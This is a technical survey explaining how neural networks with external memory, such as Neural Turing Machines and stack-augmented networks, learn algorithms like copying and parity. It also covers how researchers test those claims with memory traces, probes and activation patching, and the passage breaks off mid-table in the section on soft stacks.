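# Neural networks with external memory and variable computation time: what algorithms they learn and how we know

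## What it would mean for a network to learn an algorithm

A neural network with external memory can read and change a separate table of numbers as it works. A network with variable computation time has an output that determines how many steps it spends on each input. The Neural Turing Machine of 2014 learned to use such a table, and Adaptive Computation Time of 2016 learned when to stop. These two designs set the pattern for later work. Their designers hoped that training would produce something like a small program inside the network, such as a routine for copying a list. Correct answers alone cannot show that it did, because a network can reach the same answers in several ways, and only some of them count as algorithms.

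### Networks and how they train

A neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, add the products and apply a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer below. Training begins with random weights. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer, and a procedure called backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, using many examples. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015) point out in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* that this process is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights.

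A recurrent network handles sequences by reading one symbol at a time and updating a list of numbers, its hidden state:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, and the function $g$ has the same weights at every step. Such networks were hard to train because gradients passed back through many steps tend to vanish or explode. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 eases the problem with cells that keep their contents by default. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gives the idea in simplified form as $x(t+1) = x(t) + g(\text{context})\,i(t)$. In this equation, $x(t)$ is the cell's value, $i(t)$ is the new input, and $g(\text{context})$ is a gate that the network computes from the context. The gate multiplies the input, so the cell keeps its value when the gate is zero.

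The transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's language models, has no recurrence. It processes all positions of a sequence together, through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention gives every position a score $a_i$ for each position $i$ it may draw on, and turns the scores into shares with the softmax function:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

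The shares are positive and sum to one, and the highest score gets the largest share. The position then receives an average of the others' contents weighted by these shares, and a small feedforward network processes the result.

An ordinary program that reverses a list uses more memory and runs its loop more times as the list grows. A recurrent network also takes more steps on a longer input, but exactly one per symbol, and its hidden state stays the same size. A transformer's storage grows because each position has its own vector, but its number of successive layers does not. A plain feedforward network has fixed storage and a fixed number of steps. External memory addresses the shortage of storage, and a learned stopping rule addresses the shortage of steps.

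### Why the memory has to be soft

A computer reads memory by address, so it can fetch only row 5. Gradient descent cannot directly train a network to make that kind of choice. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the choice at row 5 and the output unchanged, or switches the choice to row 6 and makes the output jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't indicate which row would have been better.

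Graves and colleagues therefore let the network read every row at once, to different degrees. The controller, which decides what to read and write, produces a weighting $w$ over the rows, and the read returns the sum $\sum_i w(i)M(i)$, where $M(i)$ is the content of row $i$. This sum changes smoothly with the weighting, so the loss has a usable slope. One way to produce the weighting is to compute the similarity between each row and a vector that the controller emits, multiply the similarities by a number $\beta$, and apply a softmax. If three rows have similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, then with $\beta = 1$ they receive about 54, 24 and 22 percent of the weight, and the read mixes all three. With $\beta = 10$ the best match receives more than 99.9 percent, so the read is almost discrete. Training can start with mixed reads and gradually sharpen them, although nothing in this method forces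 it to do so.

### What a network can express and what training finds

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which works with an unlimited tape. Their network has no external memory. It keeps the tape as two stacks, each stored as a single base-4 fraction in which the digit 1 stands for a stored zero and the digit 3 for a stored one. A stack with a one on top of a zero is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To push a zero, the network divides by four and adds 1/4, which gives 29/64. To remove it, the network multiplies by four and subtracts 1. Ordinary units can perform these operations, and 1,058 of them are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

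Siegelmann and Sontag chose the weights by hand, so their proof does not show what weights training would reach. Their construction also depends on conditions that real networks do not meet. Each stored symbol needs two more bits of precision, so a 32-bit floating-point number, with about 24 significant bits, can hold about twelve symbols. The simulation may need any number of steps, whereas a recurrent network normally takes one step per input symbol. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) argues that gradient descent is unlikely to find the solution, because slight errors in the weights wreck the encoding, which puts the solution in a steep, narrow valley of the loss. Lipton and colleagues compare these networks with the C programming language, which can also express any program but which nobody regards as a solution to machine learning. Turing completeness is also not limited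 to designs with a memory, since *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves it for the transformer.

The gap between what a network can express and what it can learn also appears in much smaller problems. Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any symbol flips the answer, so a network must use every symbol. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity at every length, and they construct a four-layer one that does so with ordinary softmax attention. Suitable weights therefore exist, but transformers have repeatedly failed to learn them. Recurrent networks fit parity easily and stay correct on longer strings, as *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) recounts.

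Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that, at large enough lengths, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it at all lengths fill a region of zero volume, which a random starting point will almost surely miss. The theorem covers only the start of training, but in their experiments trained networks still showed the same bias.

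### Four ways to compute parity

The crudest method is a lookup table with an answer for every string. It needs only one step, but a table for strings of 100 symbols has $2^{100}$ entries, about $10^{30}$.

A much smaller table will do if the network first counts the ones. Attention can count in a single layer by averaging equally over all positions, and the feedforward part then only has to store which counts are odd. This is a shortcut, because it gives right answers over the range of counts seen in training without containing a rule that covers all counts. The shortcut also explains an apparent contradiction in the theory. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that one transformer layer can compute parity, while Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that it cannot. Liu and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, wider for longer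 inputs so that it can hold a longer table of counts. The impossibility proof concerns one fixed network for all lengths, which is closer to what people mean by an algorithm.

The step-by-step procedure keeps one bit, the parity so far, and flips it whenever it reads a 1. It takes one step per symbol. A faster general procedure finds the parity of each adjacent pair of symbols, then combines these into parities for groups of four, then eight, and so on, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length.

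| Method | Successive steps for 100 symbols | What it must store | At 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of strings | constant | $2^{100}$ answers | no entry |
| Count, then table of counts | constant | 101 answers | no entry for counts above 100 |
| Combining in pairs | 7 rounds | the rule for two bits | 8 rounds |
| Running bit | 100 steps | the rule for two bits | 200 steps |

Liu and colleagues prove that the pairwise method works for every finite-state machine, meaning any process that reads symbols and moves among a fixed set of states. Many such machines need only a constant number of layers. Others, such as one that tracks repeated shuffles of five objects, need more layers as the input gets longer, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same. How much the number of steps must grow therefore depends partly on the task. A fixed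 number of layers can still handle long inputs with the pairwise method. At one round per layer, sixteen layers cover 65,536 symbols.

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly, for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input, so they also count combining in pairs as a shortcut, and a valid one. Their experiments connect this usage with the ordinary one, in which a shortcut is a flaw. They trained transformers of one to sixteen layers on random strings of 100 symbols, supplying the correct state after every symbol. On each of the 19 tasks, including parity, the best of twenty runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy after at most a million training strings, far too few to memorize the answer for every possible string. But random strings of that length seldom contain more than about 65 ones, and the transformers' accuracy fell when the share of ones differed from that in training,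 while an LSTM's stayed perfect. The transformers probably counted the ones and then looked up the answer in a table that lacked entries for counts rarely seen in training, although the team did not examine the networks' internals to confirm this.

### Evidence from longer inputs

The most common test of whether a network has learned a general procedure is length generalisation, in which the network is trained on short inputs and tested on longer ones. In the parity experiments, the LSTM passed, while the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training lengths. Such a failure rules out a working general procedure but doesn't identify the cause. Part of the cause was the codes that mark each position in a transformer's input, because longer inputs include positions whose codes the network didn't see in training. When Liu and colleagues shifted the positions at random during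 training, results improved but were still imperfect.

Success is harder to interpret. A network with a table of counts up to 200 passes every test at length 150. A network that keeps a running bit gives the same answers as one that combines pairs, so no test of outputs can tell them apart while both work correctly.

A network's errors can help show which algorithm it has learned. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow sequences of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Every shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, so the final order also has a parity, even or odd. All the models did well up to roughly the training length and then became inaccurate. Some began to get the whole answer and its parity wrong at the same length, while others kept getting the parity right for longer. The second pattern suggests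 that the network works out parity separately and then computes the rest of the answer, and models of this type generalised worse.

### Evidence from memory traces

An external memory provides a record of which rows the network read and wrote at every step, which a hidden state does not. If the weightings are sharp, a person can follow this memory trace much as a programmer steps through a program in a debugger. For example, a head that writes to rows 1, 2, 3 and so on, then returns to row 1 and reads the rows in the same order, looks like it is running a copying loop.

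The trace shows where the network looked in memory, but not what it computed from what it read. If a network reads the symbols of a parity problem from memory one row at a time, its trace is the same whether the controller keeps a running bit or a running count, though only the running bit keeps working on long inputs. A controller that is itself an LSTM also has private storage, which Graves and colleagues liken to the registers of a processor, and computation done there doesn't show up in the external memory. When the weightings are blurred, the trace may also fit several interpretations.

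Attention patterns in transformers are the nearest equivalent, and researchers have treated them with similar caution. Li and colleagues found attention heads that picked out the odd shuffles, but only in the models that seemed to compute parity separately. This is useful evidence that those models do compute parity separately, and it is stronger because the errors on long sequences had already suggested the same thing.

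### Evidence from probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to read some quantity, such as the parity so far, from a network's internal state. Probes are more informative about where and when intermediate results appear than about the final answer, which must be readable near the output of any network that solves parity. Li and colleagues predicted what probes of a transformer would find under each method. If the network handles one more shuffle per layer, the share of positions with a readable state should rise linearly with depth. If it combines pairs, the share should double with each layer. If it uses a constant-depth method, the state should become readable at every position after a fixed number of layers. They found the doubling pattern and no sign of step-by-step simulation, but stressed that such signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the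 algorithm in question.

A probe can mislead if its accuracy comes from memorising its own training data. To check for this, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes training the same probe on scrambled labels and measuring how much accuracy remains. A probe can also mislead by detecting information that the network holds but does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encode properties of sentences even when the task does not require them.

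Information can be present in part of a network without affecting the network's answer, as Huang and Chang (2025) found in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of a transformer that counts objects in images. In the last layers, a probe could read the total with more than 90 percent accuracy from the image patches containing objects, yet replacing the contents of those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but replacing the contents changed the answer, so a weak probe result does not prove that a part of the network is unused.

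Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace one such failure to how least-squares probes are fitted. For each independent direction of the internal state, an ordinary least-squares probe sets the weight to the covariance with the target divided by the variance along that direction. Where the state hardly varies, the divisor is tiny, so a slight accidental correlation produces a huge weight. They probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. The least-squares probe had the lowest reading error of the methods they compared, but changing the state along its direction brought the model's predicted decade no closer to the intended one than making no change. Penalizing large weights made the probe's readings less accurate but cut the error after an intervention by about half.

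### Evidence from interventions

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the output. Activation patching does this by copying part of the internal state from one run into another. For example, a recurrent network trained to report whether a string has an odd number of ones might read two strings with the same second half. The first half of one string has an odd number of ones, and the first half of the other has an even number. Researchers copy the hidden state at the halfway point from the odd run into the even run, then let the network finish. If the answer flips, the copied state contained the information the network used.

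The network may still have carried a count, since a count also determines parity. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would copy in a state whose count is higher by an even number, enough to push the total beyond any seen in training. The answer should stay the same if the network keeps a running bit, but become unreliable if it uses a table of counts. The test needs inputs on which the rival explanations disagree. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) emphasises that patching results hold only for the kinds of input compared.

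The direction of copying also matters, because putting a part from a correct run into a spoiled one tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Either test can miss an important part, since restoring one part has no effect when the answer needs two together, and breaking one has no effect when another can replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that language models contain such backups, which in one study compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the choice of measure and the way of spoiling the input can change the conclusion, and gives tentative evidence that some methods push a model into states it would never normally enter.

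A more general problem affects tests of whether a network implements a whole algorithm. In these tests, researchers search for a translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal state, then check it with interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. An intervention is therefore evidence for an algorithm only to the extent that the translation is simple, for example linear, and researchers must judge how simple it has to be because the experiment can't determine this.

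## The Neural Turing Machine and the copying program read from its memory

Graves and colleagues trained the Neural Turing Machine on five small tasks. For the simplest, copying a list, they wrote out the program they believed the network had learned, based on its memory trace. How far we can trust that inference depends partly on how the memory works. The memory's formulas let the network move a pointer from row to row, as a program does, but don't force it to. They also explain some of the network's mistakes.

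### Reading and writing

In all five tasks, the memory had 128 rows of 20 numbers. At each time step, the controller receives the next input and the vectors it last read from memory, then sets the parameters of one or more read heads and write heads. Each head has its own weighting $w_t(i)$ over the rows $M_t(i)$, and a read head returns the weighted sum of the rows.

A write head first erases and then adds. The controller supplies an erase vector $e_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a_t$. Each row then changes entry by entry:

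$$\tilde{M}_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\,e_t], \qquad M_t(i) = \tilde{M}_t(i) + w_t(i)\,a_t$$

Suppose one entry holds 0.8, the head puts a weight of 0.9 on that row, the erase value is 1 and the add value is 0.5. Erasing leaves 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and adding 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 brings the entry to 0.53. An ordinary program would have stored exactly 0.5, and the network's result gets closer to that value as the weight approaches 1.

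The controller can be an LSTM or a feedforward network. A feedforward controller has no hidden state, so anything it needs at a later step must pass through the memory, the head positions or the vectors it has just read. Graves and colleagues argue that this often makes the network easier to interpret, because more of its computation is visible in how it reads and writes memory. But a feedforward controller with one read head can transform only one stored vector per step, so combining two vectors in the same step requires a second read head.

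### How a head finds its row

A head computes its weighting in four operations. The first is a lookup by content, a softmax over the similarities between the rows and the controller's key vector $k_t$, multiplied by a strength $\beta_t$:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{e^{\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(i)]}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(j)]}}$$

The similarity $K$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which never exceeds 1, so a sharp lookup in a large memory needs a large $\beta_t$. If one of 128 rows matches the key exactly and the others have similarity 0, the matching row gets about 2 percent of the weight at $\beta_t = 1$ and 99.4 percent at $\beta_t = 10$.

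Next, a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 mixes the result of the lookup with the head's previous weighting:

$$w^g_t = g_t\,w^c_t + (1-g_t)\,w_{t-1}$$

At $g_t = 1$ the head jumps to the row that the lookup found, and at $g_t = 0$ it ignores the lookup and stays where it was. The controller also emits a shift weighting $s_t$, which divides a total of one among the allowed moves, such as one row back, no move and one row forward. Applying it moves the whole weighting:

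$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\,s_t(i-j)$$

Row numbers wrap around, so a step forward from the last row leads to the first. Finally, the head sharpens the result by raising each weight to a power $\gamma_t \geq 1$ and dividing by $Z_t$, the total of all these powers:

$$w_t(i) = \tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t} / Z_t$$

With these operations a head can jump to a row by its content, jump to a match and then move to a neighbouring row, or step from its last position regardless of the contents. Graves and colleagues found that a built-in shift was essential for some forms of generalisation, although content addressing alone could in principle produce all three movements, since a row could store its own address.

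### Why the pointer blurs

For example, a head might start with all its weight on row 1 and need to move forward one row at each step, with a shift weighting of 0.9 on moving forward and 0.1 on staying put. After one step, row 2 has 90 percent of the weight and row 1 has 10 percent. Each share splits the same way at the second step, so row 3 gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, row 2 gets 18 percent (9 percent moved from row 1 and 9 percent that stayed), and row 1 keeps 1 percent. At the third step, the correct row, row 4, gets only 72.9 percent.

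If the head sharpens with $\gamma_t = 2$ after every shift, it squares each weight and divides by the total. After the first shift, the weights 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, and dividing by 0.82 gives 0.988 and 0.012. The second and third steps start from this sharper weighting, so they leak much less weight.

| Row | Weight after three steps, no sharpening | Weight after three steps, $\gamma_t = 2$ |
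|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.7% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| 4 (correct) | 72.9% | 98.4% |

A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a shift weighting computed with one always moves a little of the head's weight to the wrong rows. Without sharpening, a row behind the correct one has the largest share of the weight from the tenth step on, and after twenty steps the correct row has 12 percent. With sharpening, the correct row's share settles at about 98.4 percent, however far the head travels. The sharpening has to happen along the way, because once the peak has moved to the wrong row, a higher exponent only increases that row's share.

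### The copying program

For the copy task, the network received a list of random eight-bit vectors and an end marker, then had to output the list with no further input. Training used lists of 1 to 20 vectors. The trained network copied lists of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. At length 120 it made a few more isolated errors and also output one vector twice, which pushed every later vector one place back. An LSTM without external memory broke down soon after length 20, though it had about 1.35 million weights, compared with 17,162 for the Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller.

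In the memory trace, nearly all of each head's weight lay on a single row at a time. The network wrote to successive rows during the input, then read the same rows in the same order during the output, and the vectors it read matched the ones it had added. Graves and colleagues inferred a program from this. The head first moves to a start location. Until the end marker arrives, the network writes each input vector at the head's location and moves the head forward one row. It then returns the head to the start and repeatedly reads a vector, outputs it and moves forward one row. They attributed the return to the start to a content lookup and the other moves to shifts.

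The duplicated vector is modest evidence that the network uses a moving pointer, though *Neural Turing Machines* does not analyse the error further. If a read head fails to advance once, it outputs the same vector twice and stays one row behind from then on. A missed step during writing would instead overwrite a vector and lose it. If the network had looked up each vector separately, by some code for its place in the list, a failed lookup would more likely have spoiled one output and left the others in place.

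Storage limits also imply that the list must pass through the memory. A list of 120 vectors contains 960 random bits, but a feedforward controller has no storage of its own, and sharply focused heads can carry little more than their row numbers. It is still uncertain how the network controls the pointer, especially how it returns the pointer to the start.

Later networks of the same design copied more reliably. In *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, Janez Aleš (2016) again trained on lengths up to 20, then tested 10,000 lists at each of several lengths. At length 120, only 36 of the 10,000 lists contained an error, each of a single bit, and no vector was duplicated or lost. He trained only on lists with unequal numbers of ones and zeros and tested only on lists with equal numbers, so that no test list could appear in training. The French company Snips reported in *NTM-Lasagne*,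 a blog post about its open-source implementation, that training on lengths up to 5 was enough to keep the error below one bit per sequence at lengths up to 120. Beyond 128 vectors, the head wraps around and overwrites the beginning of the list. The design's successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, therefore added a way to allocate free rows.

### Repeating a list and looking up an item

In the repeat copy task, the network also received a number from one to ten, and had to output the list that many times and then emit an end marker. Graves and colleagues found that it handled lists twice as long as those in training almost perfectly. When they doubled the number of repeats instead, it still copied the list fairly accurately but lost count, and emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They suspected the cause was how they had encoded the number, as a single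 value rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, since such a code does not easily extend beyond its training range. For this reason, Snips replaced it with a row of flags, one per copy.

The trace looked like the copying program inside a loop. Before each new repetition the read head briefly visited an extra row, which Graves and colleagues took to be a marker that sent it back to the start, like a "goto" statement. Aleš's network, trained on the same ranges, made at least one error on 104 of 10,000 lists of length 20 that it had to repeat 20 times. On lists of length 10, also with 20 repeats, it made errors on 4,418. If the only problem were a pointer that drifted over time, the network should have done better on the shorter lists, because it had half as many vectors to output. Something the simple loop leaves out must also affect whether the network succeeds.

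In the associative recall task, the network saw a series of items, each consisting of three six-bit vectors between delimiters. It then saw one of the items again and had to output the item that had followed it. The network was trained on series of two to six items. With a feedforward controller and four heads, it was nearly perfect with up to 12 items, and its average error was still below one bit per sequence with 15.

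During the output in one such run, the read head went directly to the three rows that held the right answer. To explain this, Graves and colleagues examined what the network had written to memory. At the delimiter after each item, it wrote an extra vector, different each time. After the query, the key for the content lookup matched the vector stored after the same item earlier, and the head then moved one row forward, to where the next item began. They concluded that the network compresses each item into a code that fits in a single row, computes the same code again from the query, finds the matching row and moves to the row after it. The match between the key and the stored vector makes this explanation more convincing than head movements alone would. However, they reported the match for only one run and did not change a code to see whether the answer changed.

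### Counting and sorting

In the dynamic N-gram task, each sequence had 200 random bits, and the probability of a one depended on the five bits before it. There are 32 possible contexts of five bits, and every sequence had its own table of 32 probabilities, so the network had to estimate them as it went along. The best possible estimate after a context that has been followed by $N_1$ ones and $N_0$ zeros is

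$$P(\text{next bit is } 1) = \frac{N_1 + \tfrac12}{N_1 + N_0 + 1}$$

After three ones and one zero, for example, this gives 3.5/5 = 0.7. The Neural Turing Machine came slightly closer to this ideal than the LSTM did but never reached it.

Whenever the same context came up, the network read the same memory row, then wrote to it on the next step, after receiving the following bit. The vectors it added for a one and for a zero were clearly opposed. The writes became fainter as a context recurred, which Graves and colleagues suggested may mean that the row held a ratio and not two counts. The write formula supports this suggestion. With an erase vector of ones, a write turns the old content $M$ into $(1-w)M + w\,a$, where $w$ is the write weight and $a$ is the added vector. If $w$ is 1 the first time, 1/2 the second and 1/3 the third, the row always holds the exact average of everything written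 to it. Plain counts would need writes of equal strength. The network also made a bad prediction after the context 01101, just when it appeared to read the row for 01111, which fits with each context having its own row.

For the priority sort, the network received 20 vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 to see whether the network would learn a binary heap sort, a standard method that arranges items in a tree. It appeared to learn a simpler method, using each vector's priority to determine where to write it in memory. To test this, they fitted a straight line from priority to write location, and the line closely matched the observed locations. The network then read the rows in order. This method sorts the vectors without comparing their priorities.

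The straight line cannot fully explain how the network sorts. If it spread 20 random priorities over all 128 rows, at least two would share a row nearly four times out of five, and the fit does not explain how the network would keep those vectors apart. The method also requires priorities spread over a known range, whereas a heap sort works for any numbers. Graves and colleagues described tests on longer inputs for copying, repeat copying and associative recall, but not for sorting or N-grams. For these two tasks, the evidence that the network learned an algorithm consists of its accuracy in training and the traces.

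### Getting the training to work

Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results, partly because the original team released no code. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, found seven open-source versions. Three had reports of gradients becoming "not a number" values, which ended the training. The original description also left several choices open, including what the memory should contain at the start of a sequence. Five of the seven versions filled the memory with random numbers.

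Collier and Beel compared three ways to set the memory's starting contents: random values, values learned during training, and a constant 0.000001 in every entry. They trained ten networks with each method on three of the five original tasks. Networks that started with the constant value learned fastest on all three. On copying, they reached near-zero error about 3.5 times faster than networks with learned contents, while those with random contents did not solve the task in the time allowed. On repeat copying, the constant value was about 1.4 times faster than either alternative, and on associative recall it was 1.15 times faster than learned contents and 5.3 times faster than random ones. A likely reason is that identical rows are all equally similar to any key, so a lookup begins without accidental matches.

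Their version learned about as fast as the original, which confirms that the design can learn these tasks. But they tested it only on inputs of the same lengths as in training, so they did not check whether it generalises to longer inputs, and that generalisation is the main evidence for the claim about algorithms.

The sharpening formula is another source of instability, as Faria and Candido Junior (2026) explain in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*. If a weighting is spread evenly over 128 rows, each weight is $2^{-7}$. Raising each weight to the power of 22 gives $2^{-154}$, which is smaller than any positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Every weight becomes zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. Faria and Candido Junior avoid this by calculating with logarithms. They also start every head on the first row.

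They trained this more stable version on six tasks, including parity, string reversal and binary addition, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested it on inputs of 41 to 120. For each task they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. On every task, the best of the ten made no errors, while the best LSTM reached at most 14 percent accuracy and the best transformer at most 65 percent. However, the training data for several tasks spelled out the intermediate steps. For parity, the network had to output the parity so far after every symbol, and each output became part of its next input. The data therefore supplied the running-bit procedure, and the network only had to carry it out reliably.

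Average accuracy was 97 percent, but only 35 percent of the runs were perfect. Most of the trained networks had therefore learned something that nearly always worked but was not fully general. This limits how much anyone can conclude from a single trace, because two networks with the same design and training data may have learned procedures of different quality.

A network can also copy without the jump back to the start that the 2014 program uses. Faria and Candido Junior built a simplified Neural Turing Machine without content lookup, whose heads can only step back, stay or step forward. Its best runs were also perfect on all six tasks, one of which was to output a string twice. A read head could, for instance, wait at the first row while a separate write head moves ahead.

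### Binary arithmetic and the case for feedforward controllers

Copying and recall require a network to find stored vectors but barely require it to combine them. Castellini (2019), in *Learning Numeracy*, therefore trained Neural Turing Machines to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 8 bits, starting with the lowest bit, and tested them on numbers of up to 48 bits. On addition, the version with a feedforward controller had the lowest error at every length. The version with an LSTM controller did slightly worse than an ordinary LSTM.

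The traces also differed. The feedforward version stored the first number in consecutive rows. As each bit of the second number arrived, it read the matching bit of the first and wrote a result to another row. This was more efficient than what Castellini had expected, which was for it to take in both numbers before adding. The LSTM version began by writing something to memory, presumably the first number, but gradually stopped, and near the end it read just one row. Castellini concluded that it had probably moved the work into its hidden state, which the trace does not show.

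This partly supports the view of Graves and colleagues that feedforward controllers are more transparent. Even in the clearer addition trace, Castellini did not locate the carry, the extra one that passes from each column to the next. A feedforward controller has no internal memory, so the carry must have been stored in the external memory's contents or in the position of a head. In multiplication, both versions beat the ordinary LSTM on longer numbers, but their error grew in proportion to the length. A network that got a fixed share of bits wrong would show the same growth, so this result does not show that either version learned a general procedure. The feedforward trace for multiplication showed sparse, scattered reads and writes, and Castellini could only suggest that the network was mixing the two numbers as they came in.

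In *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines*, Deleu and Dureau (2016) trained a Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller to decide whether strings of fewer than 12 parentheses were balanced. The usual method keeps a stack of the parentheses that are still open, and some earlier networks had a built-in stack. This network wrote almost nothing to memory. Its read head moved one way at each opening parenthesis and the other way at each closing one, so its position represented the current depth of nesting, which could not be seen from the memory's contents alone.

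The network separated balanced from unbalanced strings perfectly at up to about 20 times the training length, and then its performance slowly declined. Deleu and Dureau thought that the head was probably running out of its 128 rows. That seems doubtful if they drew the test strings as they drew the training strings, uniformly from all balanced strings, because a random balanced string of 240 symbols typically nests only about 18 deep. Another possible cause is that the head gradually blurred. They also left part of the mechanism unexplained. The head's position can influence the controller only through the vector the head returns, so some rows must have had different contents. The network also kept rejecting a string after an error in it, although the controller has no hidden state to record the error.

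### Checking a program read from a trace

In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) objected that earlier studies had relied on "shallow, single-case visualization without any further verification". They trained a Neural Turing Machine with an LSTM controller and 20 memory rows to reverse lists of up to 5 vectors, and it also reversed lists of up to 10. They recorded 500 runs on lists of the same length and averaged each head's position at every step. From these averages they inferred a program in which the network writes the vectors to consecutive rows from row 17 on, wrapping around after the last row, then at the end marker places the read head on the last vector and steps backwards.

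A head that divides its weight equally between rows 16 and 18 has the same average position as one entirely on row 17, so Wang and colleagues also checked what the rows contained. If the program was right, a given row at a given step should hold, say, the third input vector. They collected the contents of that row from all 500 runs, labelled each with the vector expected under the program, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. Vectors with the same label formed tight clusters when the labels came from the proposed program, but were jumbled when the labels came from a wrong hypothesis.

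This improves on a single trace because it tests a specific prediction on many inputs. But the clusters, like a probe, confirm only that the information is in the row, not that the network uses it to produce the output. With an LSTM controller, the same information might also be in the hidden state. The same network failed to generalise on a second task, evaluating arithmetic expressions. For that task, Wang and colleagues inferred a program only for a different network, which had a stack and had succeeded. Examples drawn from networks that work probably make networks with memory seem more orderly than they usually are.

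None of these studies intervened on the memory to test the proposed program, and no one appears to have published such a test for a Neural Turing Machine since. Such a test would be easier here than in most networks, because the memory is separate from the controller and each row is supposed to have a definite role. In the copying network, an experimenter could replace the fifth stored vector before the output begins. If the network follows the proposed program, only the fifth output should change. Moving the read head forward by one row during the output should make the network skip one vector and then continue in order. In associative recall, the experimenter could exchange the codes of two items, A and B, and then present A as the query. If the network finds its answer through the code, it should now return the item that followed B. If it still returns the item that followed A, it must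 be using something else, such as the stored vectors of the item itself.

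## Networks with stacks and tapes, tested on formal languages

A Neural Turing Machine can reach any row of its memory at any step, so training has to find a useful access pattern among many possible ones. Other designs restrict the controller to a stack or a tape. The theory of computation predicts which tasks each kind of memory can handle, and researchers can check whether trained networks match these predictions.

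### One task for each level

The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, ranks formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) by the simplest kind of machine that can recognise them. Every machine has a controller with a fixed number of states, and the kinds of machine differ in the memory attached to the controller.

Parity is at the lowest level, called regular, because its running bit has only two states. No fixed number of states is enough to reverse strings of any length, because there are $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$, each with a different reversal, and the machine must distinguish them all. A machine with a stack can reverse a string by pushing each symbol on top of the last one, then popping, or removing, them from the top, so that they come out in reverse order. Reversal is at the context-free level.

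A machine with a single stack cannot copy a string, because the first symbol to output is at the bottom and the machine would have to discard everything above it. With a tape, the head can move back to the first symbol without erasing the others. Copying therefore belongs to the context-sensitive level, where the tape's length is limited in proportion to the input. The Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape, is above that level.

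### How a soft stack works

Pushing and popping are all-or-nothing choices, which gradient descent cannot train directly. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, made them soft. Their controller outputs probabilities for push, pop and no-op (leave the stack alone), and the new stack is a blend of the three possible results:

$$s_t[i] = p_{\text{push}}\,s_{t-1}[i-1] + p_{\text{pop}}\,s_{t-1}[i+1] + p_{\text{no-op}}\,s_{t-1}[i]$$

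Position 0 is the top of the stack, where the push term uses a new value from the controller. Suppose the stack holds 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 from the top down, the new value is 0.5, and the probabilities are 0.8 for push and 0.1 each for pop and no-op.

| Position | After a pure push | After a pure pop | Unchanged | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
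| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.26 |

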